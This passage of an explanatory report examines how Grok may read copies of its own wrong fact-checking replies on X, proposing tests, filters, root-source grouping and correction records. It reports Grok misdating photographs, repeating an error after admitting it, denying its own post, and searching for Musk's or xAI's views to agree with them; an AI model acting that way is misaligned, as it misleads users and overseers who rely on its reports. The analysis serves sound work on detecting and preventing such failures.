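Suppose that excluding the @grok account gives 90 wrong answers in 200, or 45%. Excluding Grok's own posts has then removed 10 of the 25 points. The other 15 could come from copies of those posts on other accounts, from false posts that weren't based on Grok's, or from anything else that changed after the first wrong reply.

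The 10-point estimate is much less certain than the 25-point difference. Its 95% interval runs from just above 0 to just under 20, so Grok's own posts could explain almost none of the difference or most of it. Four times as many runs, 800 per setting, would halve the width of that interval.

Even in this example, 30 of the 55 points would remain with no later posts, so more than half of the errors Grok makes with all posts are ones it would probably have made anyway.

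If the error rate falls with images off, screenshots of Grok's replies may have contributed to the errors. But this setting also hides other photographs of the same street, and losing those could raise the error rate. The tester would have to check which pictures Grok found.

Two hundred runs on one photograph also measure only how Grok behaves on that photograph. Testing forty photographs, with five runs each per setting, would use the same number of runs and give better evidence about Grok in general, provided the analysis treats each photograph as one observation. Indicator's *Who gets grokked the most* describes a public tracker of the posts that draw the most fact-check requests, which could supply recent cases.

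### Problems with the live test

The date limit works in whole days, counted in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so it cannot stop a search partway through a day. Suppose somebody posts the flood photograph at 9:00 on 28 September and Grok first misdates it at 15:00. If the search stops before the 28th, it misses the photographer's post and everything residents wrote that morning. If it stops before the 29th, it includes nine hours of posts from after the mistake.

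With the earlier cutoff, the search may find nothing relevant. Nous Research's *X (Twitter) Search*, a guide to using xAI's tool in Nous Research's software, warns that Grok still answers when the filters leave no matching posts, but without citations. Runs with the earlier cutoff would then measure how Grok performs with no evidence, whereas the test needs ordinary evidence that excludes Grok's earlier replies.

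Stopping the search early also removes outside reporting, whichever day the tester chooses. If a news agency published the correct date on the second day, its report would lower the error rate in the search that includes all posts and hide some of the harm done by copies. If several people independently misremembered the flood, their posts would raise that error rate and make a loop look stronger than it was. Excluding @grok instead avoids this problem because it keeps all the outside posts. But it also keeps every screenshot and paraphrase of Grok's replies, and the tool can exclude at most 20 accounts.

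Thread fetches ignore the date limit and the list of excluded accounts. Even when its search is limited to early posts, Grok can open the thread under one of them and read its own later replies. The response record lists each function the model called, so the tester can see which runs fetched a thread. Discarding those runs could bias the result, because the model chooses when to fetch threads and may do so more often when it is unsure. It would be better to report the result with and without them.

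The tester should also leave web search off. xAI documents filters for web domains but no date limit, so even in the early setting a search could return an article that repeats Grok's answer.

With all posts available, the search records might show that runs that retrieved a copy were wrong more often than runs that didn't, but that wouldn't prove the copy caused the errors. Grok may have misidentified the flood at once, searched for "2021 flood" and found the copies as a result. Separating these explanations requires a comparison in which the tester controls which posts are available.

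Old cases are harder to test because a later model may have learned about the event in training. A 2026 model asked about Hana's photograph might draw on AP's caption, or an article about Grok's mistake, from its training data, whatever the search returned. It might also have learned the mistake itself. Adding a test with all search turned off would show how well the model does from its training and the picture alone. Testing within days of an event would avoid most of the problem.

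Finally, the public bot may behave differently from the developer version because it receives the surrounding thread, while a developer's request contains only what the developer includes. Its instructions may also differ. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a Grok 4 system prompt that told the model to reject "inappropriate or vulgar" earlier Grok output if it appeared in search results. A developer run would presumably lack that instruction, though it wouldn't apply to a politely worded reply with a wrong date.

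Renault and colleagues found that the developer versions agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, which also suggests that the two differ. A loop in the public bot's threads could contribute to that gap, but so could an older model or different instructions. The public bot could therefore have a loop even if tests of the developer tool found none.

### A private pool with planted copies

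Testers can avoid several of these problems by building the evidence pool themselves. They could photograph a flooded street, never publish the picture, and write 20 posts about it. One post would be the photographer's caption giving the correct date, and the others would be the sort of remarks neighbours make. They would then give the posts and the picture directly to the model, with live search off.

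When the model produces a wrong date, the testers save that answer and use it to make several versions of the pool. Each version has the same 20 posts plus five more:

- five harmless posts on another subject, so that every version is about the same length;
- five copies of the model's wrong answer, posted by @grok;
- the same five copies under ordinary users' names;
- five false posts that give the same date for reasons of their own.

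The difference in error rate between the copies and the harmless posts measures the effect of the copies. If the copies cause more errors under Grok's name than under other names, the model is giving extra weight to its own account. If the false posts with their own reasons raise the error rate as much as the copies do, the model is responding to repeated claims in general rather than to its own wording.

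The testers know exactly what the model received, so they don't have to rely on a filter that might miss something. The model can't have learned about an unpublished photograph. A private pool also keeps the false posts off X, where real users would see them and Grok might find them later.

A private pool can't show how often the real search returns a copy, so the testers also need the search records from the live test. Suppose planted copies raise the error rate from 30% to 60%, and the live records show that Grok received a copy in 40 of 200 runs. If a copy found on X raises the error rate as much as a planted one, copies add 0.2 × 30 = 6 percentage points to the live error rate. The 30-point rise is also an estimate of the added error in the reproduction ratio.

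Schuster and colleagues studied repeated claims in a controlled setting of this kind, but nobody appears to have published an equivalent experiment on Grok, or on any chatbot reading copies of its own replies on a social network.

### The nearest thing to a direct count

There also seems to be no published count of how often the public @grok account retrieves its own replies. The closest figure comes from Triedman and Mantzarlis, who counted 232 citations to @grok in Grokipedia. Grokipedia has about 40,000 more citations to X than Wikipedia does, so those 232 are less than 0.6% of its citations to X. The share could be much higher for the public bot, because it searches fresh posts about disputed events, where its own replies may be far more common.

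Researchers could get closer with existing data. The *ShareChat* dataset has 14,415 conversations from Grok's app, of which 8,242 include sources. *ShareChat* counts those sources by website, so a link to one of Grok's replies and a link to a photographer's post both count as X. If the released data keep the full links, researchers could recount them by account to find out how often Grok cites itself in the app.

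*@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), the largest public collection of Grok's conversations on X, is less suitable. It provides identifiers for 182,707 threads from March to early October 2025. With the posts' text and times, researchers could check whether a wrong reply in a thread tends to precede another one. But the dataset doesn't record what Grok searched for or found, and Grok will probably misidentify the same picture more than once, so this pattern would appear even if the earlier replies didn't cause the later errors.

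## Keeping a chatbot's own answers out of its evidence

xAI could start filtering Grok's old replies out of its evidence without knowing how often Grok retrieves them. The filter may have to be thorough, judging by an experiment that Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They gave the model a question and a set of web pages and collected ten answers. Then they turned one answer into an article, put it in place of one of the pages, and asked again.

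Many of the questions asked for a comparison, such as who the best streamers on Twitch are. With the original pages, all ten answers named exactly the same streamers (or restaurants, or products) for about 3% of these questions. Replacing one page with the model's own article raised this to 22.8%, and replacing every page raised it to 28.7%, so a single self-written page accounted for most of the increase.

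Druck and Smith, who work at a marketing firm, left out factual questions because answers to those should agree anyway, so their result is about variety, not accuracy. But if Grok behaves similarly, a filter that catches 90% of copies could remove much less than 90% of their effect.

### Excluding accounts and sites

The simplest remedy is to stop the search from returning Grok's posts. In the developer tool, a programmer can add @grok to a list of excluded accounts. According to xAI, the list applies to every keyword and semantic search, so even a search for @grok's posts by name won't return them. The setting takes one line of code and adds no delay.

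The exclusion doesn't apply to thread fetches, so a fetched thread can still include Grok's replies. xAI documents no setting that turns off thread fetches alone. xAI also counts parent and quoted posts among the posts fetched, and it is unclear whether the exclusion removes a @grok post that someone else has quoted.

Screenshots and paraphrases of Grok's answers also get past the filter, because other accounts post them. Excluding those accounts too isn't practical, because the exclusion list holds only 20 names, or 10 in one of the toolkits programmers use, and hundreds of users reposted Grok's answer about the pictures in Sanders's post.

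A similar setting for web searches excludes up to five sites. xAI's *Web Search* uses grokipedia.com as its example, though the same page also shows how to limit a search to that site. Excluding Grokipedia probably loses little, since more than half of its articles were adapted from Wikipedia, which stays searchable. Excluding it doesn't filter out news sites that quote Grok.

A @grok post in the list of sources is an obvious sign that the exclusion has failed. If the list has none but the answer repeats an odd detail from an old reply, a copy of that reply has probably got through. If Grok's own replies were the only posts about a picture, the exclusion leaves it nothing to read. Grok then answers without citations, which Nous Research's software marks as "degraded: true". A fact-checking bot should treat that mark as a reason to decline to answer.

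### Telling the model to ignore its earlier answers

xAI tried instructions in July 2025, and Willison reproduces the wording. One change concerned opinions. When users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it had searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could agree with them. xAI added a line requiring independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

xAI made the other change after the surname incident. For questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, it added a warning that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" and an instruction to avoid searching there. It later added the words "even when asked".

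Neither change covers a question about a flooded street. The first is about preferences, though a model might interpret "stated beliefs" to include a date, and the second applies only to questions about Grok. xAI seems to have regarded prompt changes as a stopgap. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes a comment in the 13 July prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

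Outsiders can't be sure what the bot's instructions are now. xAI, which calls itself SpaceXAI on the code-sharing site GitHub, publishes prompts there for the chat app and for @grok. In September 2026, GitHub showed that they were last updated on 18 November 2025, although the company had released new models since, so the published copy may be out of date. In July 2025, Willison noticed that xAI had blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on a prompt line that had never appeared in the published versions, and he criticised the company for updating them by hand.

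xAI could write a broader instruction, such as "Do not use posts by @grok, or posts that repeat them, as evidence." It would cost almost nothing, and might help with Grok's own posts, threads and labelled screenshots. It can't help with "that flood pic is from 2021". Nothing in that post connects it to Grok, and the model has no memory of what it told somebody else an hour ago.

A chatbot may recognise a copy and still count it as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this with medical reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised that two reports came from the same clinical trial in all ten runs, but in all five separate runs where it had to weigh the evidence, it counted the second report as independent confirmation.

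In a related test, the researchers either told the models how the reports were connected or gave them a general rule about such reports. GPT-5.5 stopped double counting in all five runs and still gave credit to a report from a separate trial. Alibaba's Qwen kept double counting under both instructions. Five runs are very few, but they show that an instruction can work on one model and not on another.

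Warnings can also have too strong an effect. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave models three copies of a news report, each under a different outlet's name, and then added a note that all three came from one source.

| Model | Accepted the claim without the note | Accepted it with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini Pro | 76% | 0% |

Gemini Pro accepted fewer claims from three copies with the note than from a single unlabelled report, where it had accepted 64%. It also rejected true claims, apparently because it treated the note as a warning. If xAI labelled posts "repeats an earlier Grok answer", a model might reject dates that Grok had got right.

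This failure rarely shows in an answer, because a model can rely on a copy of its earlier answer without mentioning it. To detect it, the tester has to plant copies and see whether the error rate changes.

### Matching posts against the reply log

xAI presumably has a record of everything Grok has posted, including replies that have since disappeared from X. Before the model reads a retrieved post, software could compare it with that log. For a screenshot, it would first extract the words from the picture. This could catch Grok's own posts however they arrive, along with screenshots, notes and articles that stay close to Grok's wording, and some paraphrases.

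*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) tested the same idea for detecting machine-written text. It stored 15 million outputs from one model and searched them for close matches in meaning to the text being checked. The method caught 80% to 97% of paraphrased outputs and wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts. At more than 300,000 replies a day, Grok would produce 15 million in about seven weeks.

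Copies of Grok's answers are probably harder to detect. The paraphrases in that test came from a program that rewrote whole passages, whereas X users shorten an answer to a few words. A post like "That flood pic is from 2021" has only six words to match, and someone who misremembered the flood on their own could have written it.

Even a 1% false alarm rate can matter. Suppose Grok's searches return 10,000 posts, and 100 of them are copies of its earlier answers. The filter catches between 80 and 97 of the copies but also wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900 posts, so at least half of its flags are wrong. If 2,500 of the posts are copies, it catches at least 2,000 of them and wrongly flags only 75 other posts. Its flags are therefore more reliable on subjects where copies are already common.

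A match also doesn't show who copied whom. If Grok accurately repeats an agency's caption, the caption will also match the log. Comparing each post only with older replies avoids flagging the original caption, but a newspaper's reprint the next day would still look like a copy of Grok's reply. The filter should therefore treat a match as a reason to trace the claim, but not as sufficient reason to delete anything.

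Only xAI can filter out Grok's own answers properly, because anyone else would have to build a log from Grok's public replies, about 15% of which are unavailable after 48 hours. xAI would have to pay for reading screenshots and comparing every retrieved post with Grok's past replies. People would need to check samples of what the filter kept and removed to find its mistakes. The worst misses would be posts that look unrelated to an old reply but share a strange error with it.

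### Grouping copies by root source

The log doesn't help when 20 newspapers reprint one agency caption, or when a copy is too short to match. A more general remedy is to group retrieved posts by original source and count each group once.

Account names are a poor basis for the groups. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when three copies came from one outlet, but 71% when they came from three outlets. Copies on X nearly always come from different accounts, so they would resemble the three-outlet copies, which the model found more convincing.

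X records some connections between posts, such as replies, quotations and reposts. Software has to infer the others, and shared mistakes are the best clue. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turns this clue into a calculation. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so independent sources can easily agree on the true one. If two sources give the same false answer, one may have copied the other.

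In their example, five databases list the employers of five researchers. Only one database is right about all five, and two copied from a third. A majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. Ignoring the two copiers leaves one wrong, and giving more weight to the most accurate database corrects that one too.

The calculation needs three numbers:

- ε is the chance that an independent source gets a detail wrong.
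- n is the number of possible false answers, all equally likely.
- c is the chance that a copier took a given detail from the other source.

The odds that one source copied the other change with each detail that both mention:

| The two sources give | Odds of copying multiplied by | With ε = 0.2, n = 10, c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | (1 − ε + cε) ÷ (1 − ε) | 1.2 |
| The same false answer | (cn + ε − cε) ÷ ε | 40 |
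| Different answers | 1 − c | 0.2 |

Suppose there is initially a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) that one post about a flood copied another. If both posts give the same wrong year, the chance rises to about 91% (odds of about 10). If they agree only on a correct street name, it rises to 23% (odds of 0.3).

The 91% assumes ten equally likely wrong years. If the picture closely resembles one famous flood, people may think of only one wrong year. In that case (n = 1), a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by 4.2, and the chance of copying is only about 51%. Dong and colleagues extend their model to cover uneven false answers, but someone still has to estimate how likely each mistake is. A rare slip such as the spelling "Houdieda" is much better evidence of a common source than a wrong date that everybody finds plausible.

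The software also has to identify which answers are false, which is what a fact-checker is trying to find out. Dong and colleagues estimate the copying and the truth in turn, using each estimate to improve the other. This could fail on a new photograph if nearly all the first posts repeat the same error. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that the method is ineffective when the copied source is accurate, because there are few mistakes to share. The method would therefore often miss copies of Grok's right answers, though these do less harm than copies of its wrong ones.

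Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, study what happens after the sorting. Their software deletes exact duplicates within a group, keeps passages that add something, and gives the model the group as one item. To measure the effect of grouping, they presented the same 160 words from a single document, in the same order, either as one item or as four items of 40 words.

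Across four small open models, splitting the text raised the preference for the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four separate sources into one item lowered that preference by 9 to 32 points. Grouping errors are therefore harmful in both directions. If the software misses a connection, it counts a copy as a separate source, and if it finds a connection that doesn't exist, it counts several sources as one.

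Liu and colleagues also prove that no program can always recover the right groups from the text alone, because posts with identical wording can have different origins.

Knowing which reports share a source can help considerably. In each of 300 test cases, *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) combined 16 reports that all went back to one source and produced a range for the true value. The range contained the true value in 40% of cases when the calculation treated the reports as independent, and in 86% when it accounted for their common origin.

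#### Twelve posts about the flood

Suppose Grok retrieves 12 posts about the flood photograph. One is its own reply dating the picture to 2021, and eight others repeat it. Two more give 2021 without a source. The last has a news agency's caption with today's date.

| Way of counting | For 2021 | For today |
|---|---|---|
| Every post | 11 | 1 |
| Every post except @grok's | 10 | 1 |
| Each copy counts as 0.2 | 4.6 | 1 |
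| One per root source, if the two unsourced posts are independent | 3 | 1 |
| One per root source, if the two unsourced posts are copies | 1 | 1 |
| Only identified root sources outside Grok's output | 0 | 1 |

Excluding @grok's account barely changes the count. The 0.2 comes from Dong and colleagues, who give a copy a weight of 1 − c because the copier may have worked out some details independently. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares several such rules, including discounts for overlapping reports.

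Counting root sources removes most of the false majority, but today's date still loses the vote or at best ties, because a vote gives an agency's record the same weight as a stranger's remark. With the weights used earlier for Grok's reply and the caption, the chance that the picture is old is 4%. That chance rises to 8% if the two unsourced posts are independent and each multiplies the odds by 1.5. Treating all 11 posts as separate evidence of the same quality as Grok's reply would raise it above 99.9%, despite the caption.

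The last row follows a rule from *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), under which two items confirm each other only if each has at least one recognised root source and they share none. An unsourced post therefore can't confirm anything. The rule is strict and will sometimes reject an honest witness's post because she didn't explain how she knew.

Tracing 12 posts takes extra searches and slows the answer. To check the grouping, people would have to trace a sample by hand and count missed and invented connections separately.

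### Declining without an outside source

The strictest remedy is to let Grok state when or where a picture was taken only if a root source outside its own output establishes it. This could be an agency record giving the photographer, time and place, or an older copy of the same picture. Without such a source, Grok would answer "not verified".

Unlike excluding, matching or grouping posts, this rule can prevent new errors, because it doesn't accept the model's impression of a picture as a source. That matters for the Gaza photographs, where the mistakes probably began with a resemblance to older pictures. Under this rule, Grok would have needed a copy from 2014 to date Hana's photograph to that year, and TinEye found none. Grok would have had to answer "not verified" or, if it had opened AP's archive, give the right date.

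The source must also contain the picture in question. A real photograph of Amal Hussain in Yemen is not evidence of where al-Qattaa photographed Mariam Dawwas. The check therefore includes comparing the two images, and a model that confuses them could still reach the wrong answer.

If a reverse image search finds a copy of the flood photograph from 2021, the photograph wasn't taken today, but finding no older copy is only weak evidence that it was. Grok may not have a tool for this kind of search. xAI's web search can look for relevant images, but xAI doesn't describe it as a way to find earlier copies of a given picture.

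A post that credits a news agency doesn't prove that the agency reported the claim. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight models give a message even when nothing authenticates the source, so anyone who can write a post could sway a model with a fake credit. The software should check the agency's own record instead. Grok's answer "per Reuters and multiple fact-checks" would have failed this check.

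xAI would probably need to enforce the rule in software, since most models in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues usually picked a side even when they could decline.

Under the rule, Grok would give far fewer definite answers. Only 30.4% of the public answers that Wack and Warren examined contained a link or named a source. If Grok had shown every source it had, the rule would have changed about 70% of those answers to "not verified". The real figure could be lower, because Grok may have had sources it didn't show, or higher, because some of the named sources may not have supported the answer.

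Genuine pictures would be most open to wrongful doubt in their first hours, before anyone else had documented them, because some readers would take "not verified" as a hint that a picture is fake. Grok could reduce this by being specific: "The person who posted this says she took it this morning. I found no older copy and no independent record." A resident's first-hand account is also a root source, and Grok can attribute it to her without vouching for it.

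xAI could judge the rule by comparing its results with later fact-checks. Too many "not verified" answers about pictures that already had a public record would mean that the search is poor or the rule is too strict. A confident wrong date would mean that Grok had accepted a bad source or a different picture.

### What a filter should keep

Filtering out Grok's replies also removes correct ones that can be useful. If Grok found an agency's caption yesterday, today's search may miss it. The software can solve this by using an old reply as a lead, following it to its sources and counting those as evidence instead of the reply. A correct answer based on the caption then leads back to the caption. This method loses correct guesses that have no source, but nobody could have told them from wrong ones.

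Removing criticism would be worse. A post that reads "Grok says 2014, but this is AP's picture from Saturday" matches the log because it repeats Grok's claim, but it is also the most important kind of post for Grok to read. The filter therefore has to remove only the repeated claim and leave the rest of the post in place. *Data Fusion* (2015) makes the same distinction for databases, counting values that a copier adds or revises as the copier's own contribution.

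Users sometimes ask about Grok's earlier replies. "Are you sure?" makes no sense without the reply above it, so the bot should receive that reply as part of the conversation, marked as something it may discuss but not use as evidence. If someone asks whether a screenshot of a Grok reply is genuine, the bot should answer from the log. xAI's instruction not to search X or the web on questions about Grok's own behaviour could make that harder. Without a search or access to the log, Grok might again deny a post it had made.

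### The procedure in pseudocode

```
if the user asks what Grok said:
    find the reply in the log; quote it with its date
    stop

posts = search results, excluding @grok and grokipedia.com
posts = posts + the thread, with @grok's replies marked "context only"

for each post not marked "context only":
    add any words found in its images
    for each claim in the post:
        if it matches an older Grok reply:
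            add that reply's outside sources to the leads
            if the post gives no other basis, drop the claim
        trace the claim, if kept, to its root source
        if the trail breaks off, mark the claim "unknown"

trace the leads in the same way
group everything by root source
drop the "unknown" group and any root source that is Grok's output

for each root source left:
    open it
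    keep it if it shows this picture and supports a date or place

if none is left:       answer "not verified"
if they disagree:      describe the disagreement, with links
otherwise:             give the date or place, with links
```

For the 12 flood posts, the procedure sets aside Grok's reply and drops the claims in the eight posts that repeat it. It marks the two unsourced claims "unknown". Then it opens the agency's record and answers with today's date. If the agency hadn't published yet, the answer would be "not verified", even with 11 posts supporting 2021.

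A developer outside xAI could build everything here except the complete log. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on Grok. The hardest step is tracing each claim to its root source. This took professional fact-checkers considerable work in the Boston case, while Grok's median reply arrives in under three minutes. xAI could run the full trace only for pictures that many people are asking about, and use the easier exclusions for the rest.

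## Correcting a wrong answer that is already circulating

On 28 February 2026, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. The next day, X users asked Grok about a video of the aftermath. According to *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026), Grok told some users that the video showed a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, and others that it showed a 2021 attack in Kabul. Later that day, it correctly told some users that the video was new and came from Minab. When people accused it of lying, Grok replied that it was "just updating on verification".

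That update didn't reach the people who had already been given Peshawar or Kabul as the answer. Grok answers each request anew, which is also why it could repeat its wrong answer about the Gaza photographs after admitting the mistake. The old replies stay online, where a search can find them, and screenshots remain even if somebody deletes the replies.

### A lasting correction record

xAI could keep a record of settled questions and have software check it before Grok answers. Nobody appears to have tested this on Grok, so the design here is only reasoned. For the flood photograph, it would work like this:

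1. Give the picture an identifier. Software can compute a fingerprint from the pattern of light and dark, which hardly changes when somebody shrinks the file. A claim in words needs a standard sentence, such as "this flood happened in 2021", and a search for close paraphrases.
2. Store the verified finding with its root source. The entry would give the correct date, a link to the agency's record, the name of whoever checked it and the wrong dates in circulation.
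3. Look up the picture and the claim before each answer. If either matches an entry, the model receives the finding and its source along with the question.
4. Correct the replies already posted. xAI searches its log for every reply that dated this picture to 2021, adds a correction under each one and notifies the person who asked.

Unlike a filter that removes copies, the lookup could prevent fresh errors as well as loops.

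Matching images is the hardest part. Software that requires a near-perfect match will miss cropped copies, but looser matching may attach the finding about Yazan to a real photograph from Yemen. Yazan's case would also need a separate entry for each picture.

A wrong entry would do more harm than a wrong reply. If Grok misdates a picture 30% of the time, a false entry could raise that rate to nearly 100%. Each entry therefore needs a root source outside Grok's output, and people need a way to challenge the entry.

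The fourth step matters because people tend to believe these replies. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that fact-checks by chatbots changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do. xAI could start with the few wrong replies that drew most of the views. Adding a correction is better than deleting the reply, because anyone who traces a screenshot back to the reply will find the correction.

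This step still wouldn't correct the copies. In the earlier example, 40 wrong replies led to 80 copies, so correcting every reply would leave two thirds of the wrong posts uncorrected. xAI could measure how well the lookup handles copies by using the record for a random half of matching requests and comparing their error rate with that of the other half.

Neither X nor xAI appears to have announced such a record. Indicator wrote in March 2026 that even X's head of product was correcting Grok in public. These corrections inform the executive's followers and add outside posts to the evidence available to Grok, but a correction can improve Grok's later answers only if Grok finds the post and relies on it.

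In the closest published proposal, Bobek and colleagues suggest that platforms let AI replies refer to existing Community Notes. Grok already cites notes sometimes, so X would be making this standard practice.

### What a Community Note can correct

Community Notes already has some parts of a correction record. X's public data include each note's text and the ID of the post it concerns, and most notes link to a source. People outside xAI also decide which notes appear.

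R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think tank's evaluation of notes from September 2025 to March 2026, explains how X decides which notes to show. Contributors rate a proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Software estimates each rater's political position from past ratings, and X shows the note only if raters from different sides find it helpful. A simple majority isn't enough, so a note that one side likes and the other rejects can collect dozens of ratings and still stay hidden, and most notes never get a verdict.

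A visible note can slow the spread of a false post. CJR cites a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that found that posts with visible notes got fewer reposts and likes. But in Bobek and colleagues' data, the median wait between a post and its first helpful note was 21 hours.

Notes are also a poor remedy for Grok's mistakes about genuine pictures, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. If Grok says that a new photograph from Gaza is old, a note confirming its real date can't appear under the photograph. Wack and Warren found that contributors had still written 2,981 notes confirming posts that people had asked Grok about. Raters marked these notes helpful more often (60.6%) than notes that flagged the posts as misleading (50.0%). X says it plans to let confirming notes earn helpful status.

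Until then, a note can appear under a user's post that repeats Grok's false date, since that post is misleading. A note could also appear under Grok's own reply, but replies rarely get them. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on only one of 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok to check.

### AI writers and Collaborative Notes

Since September 2025, AI programs have written notes alongside people. Indicator found that they wrote an average of 11% of helpful notes that December and about 18% in early January 2026. It also found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

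R Street's evaluation ended before that jump, but it gives the fullest comparison of quality.

| | AI writers | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Notes shown to the public | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Notes rated helpful, among those with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Notes with at least one link | 100% | 87.8% |
| "Not helpful" ratings that called the note unnecessary | 50.6% | 42.4% |

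The AI writers' notes did better with raters, but this doesn't prove they were more accurate. Raters judge helpfulness, and people on both sides of politics can miss the same mistake. The AI and human notes also covered different sets of posts. For example, many human notes are about cryptocurrency spam, which AI writers largely avoided. Only about 20% of the AI notes and 13% of the human notes had received a verdict, and these may differ from the rest.

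Quality also varied between programs. Two of the 24 active AI accounts had success rates of 31.6% and 46.2%, well below the human average. R Street found that the AI notes that raters judged unhelpful, 2.3% of the total, often gave correct facts under posts that were jokes or made some other point.

The sources matter more than the ratings for anyone trying to break a loop. AI notes often linked to news agencies and fact-checkers such as Reuters, AP and Snopes. If Grok follows such a link to a photographer's record, it has a root source outside the loop. Human notes often linked to pages on X, which might be an eyewitness's post, a help page or a copy of Grok's own answer. Neither kind of link is a guarantee, as the unapproved Boston note showed.

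#### Grok as a note writer

In February 2026, X began testing Collaborative Notes, which an AI drafts and people help revise. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) cites Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, as saying that Grok writes the drafts. At first, only contributors with "top writer" status could start a Collaborative Note.

When a top writer requests a note on a post, Grok drafts it. Contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, and the system decides whether a new version is a meaningful improvement. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) explains that this cycle of feedback and revision repeats until the note's rating settles at helpful or the note locks after two weeks.

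Grok could write a note and later cite it in a reply as confirmation. Nobody appears to have documented a case. If it happened, Grok would be citing itself, but people would have had a chance to object to the note first, and one of them might have added an outside source. A careful reader would count the sources the note links to and would not count Grok and the note as two separate sources.

#### Whether agreement with a note means anything

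*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) defends AI writers by arguing that human contributors still decide which notes appear. It also reports that AI writers speed up notes and increase the number rated helpful. There is evidence that human control works. CJR found AI drafts that said Donald Trump's presidency had ended in 2021 or called him a private citizen while he was in office, and raters kept them from appearing. Raters never approved the Boston note either, but they couldn't stop people from sharing screenshots of it.

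A note writer and Grok may use the same model or read the same posts, so their mistakes may not be independent. R Street couldn't determine who runs most of the AI accounts or which models they use. Suppose Grok and a note-writing program each misdate 30% of photographs. If their mistakes are independent, both will misdate only 9% of them. If they use the same model and search the same posts, both could misdate nearly 30%, and a reader would learn almost nothing new from their agreement.

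Human raters reduce this problem if they open the sources, but not if they check a note by asking Grok. *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025) proposes using people's ratings to train the models that write notes. If xAI trained Grok this way, Grok's replies and notes might also come to share blind spots. This risk is inferred rather than measured.

So far, notes and Grok disagree often enough to show that one isn't simply repeating the other. Wack and Warren's percentages imply that, among posts with displayed notes on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it had called about a fifth true. Some of these disagreements are mild, because 37.4% of the notes involved addressed framing, missing context or side details rather than the main claim. The posts date from January and February 2026, when AI programs wrote a much smaller share of notes than in May.

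### The decline in human notes

People may be writing fewer Community Notes just as Grok needs outside corrections. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that used data from the three months before Grok's launch on X in March 2025 to project Community Notes activity without it. In the three months after launch, note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly below the projection.

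Renault, Mosleh and Rand also found a substantial drop in proposed notes. They suspect that chatbots may be replacing notes more than complementing them, but caution that their paper "does not provide evidence of a causal effect".

The same caution applies to the projection, because the three months before the launch included a US presidential inauguration, which may have made Community Notes unusually busy. If so, activity could have fallen even without Grok. A stronger test would need a comparison group, such as users who couldn't yet call Grok.

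Bobek and colleagues' data provide some evidence that people aren't replacing requests for Community Notes with requests to Grok. Posts that drew more Grok requests were neither more nor less likely to draw a request for a note, after the researchers allowed for other differences. But every post in that comparison had drawn at least one Grok request, so the result can't show whether people had given up on Community Notes altogether.

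The AI writers don't seem to have caused a further collapse in human note-writing at first. In R Street's data, people wrote between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, with no clear fall as AI output grew. The supply of helpful notes is still fragile because it depends on few people. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the top 1% of authors had written 36% of all helpful notes since 2024.

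### Publishing a correction that Grok can find

Fact-checkers can get their findings into Grok's answers. ASL19 counted 560 Grok replies in 17 languages that mentioned the fact-checker Factnameh by 8 April 2026. Many were about the Minab school, which Factnameh had identified as the location of key footage. These replies show that Factnameh's work reached Grok, but the count doesn't measure how many wrong answers it prevented.

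Nobody has tested the following steps together, and the evidence for each varies.

| What to do | Why | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Put the finding in the headline and first sentence, with both the true and the false version | People search for the false version | Other models favoured text that matched the question; untested on Grok |
| Link the original record, such as the agency's page for the photograph | Grok and its users can check the root source | Reasoned |
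| Avoid posting a bare screenshot of the false reply | It could enter the pool as one more copy | Reasoned |
| Let AI crawlers read the page, and add ClaimReview | Software can find the page and identify the claim and verdict | ASL19 recommends it; no measured effect on Grok |
| Post the finding in the disputed thread, in the languages people are using there | A thread fetch or a search in that language may return it | Reasoned |
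| Request a Community Note on posts that repeat the false claim | A visible note may reach both readers and Grok | Grok cited the note on the fake airport video |

Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) is a good model for the headline. It gives the true place, the false one and the source of the mistake in one line, so people searching for a fire in either city could find it. If a fact-checker needs to show Grok's reply, the word "false" should be on the image itself so that it stays there when other people share the image, and the post should give the correct finding in text.

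ClaimReview is a format for labelling the claim and the verdict in a web page's code. Letting crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search services, access a site is simpler, but fact-checkers often overlook it. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked AI crawlers and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

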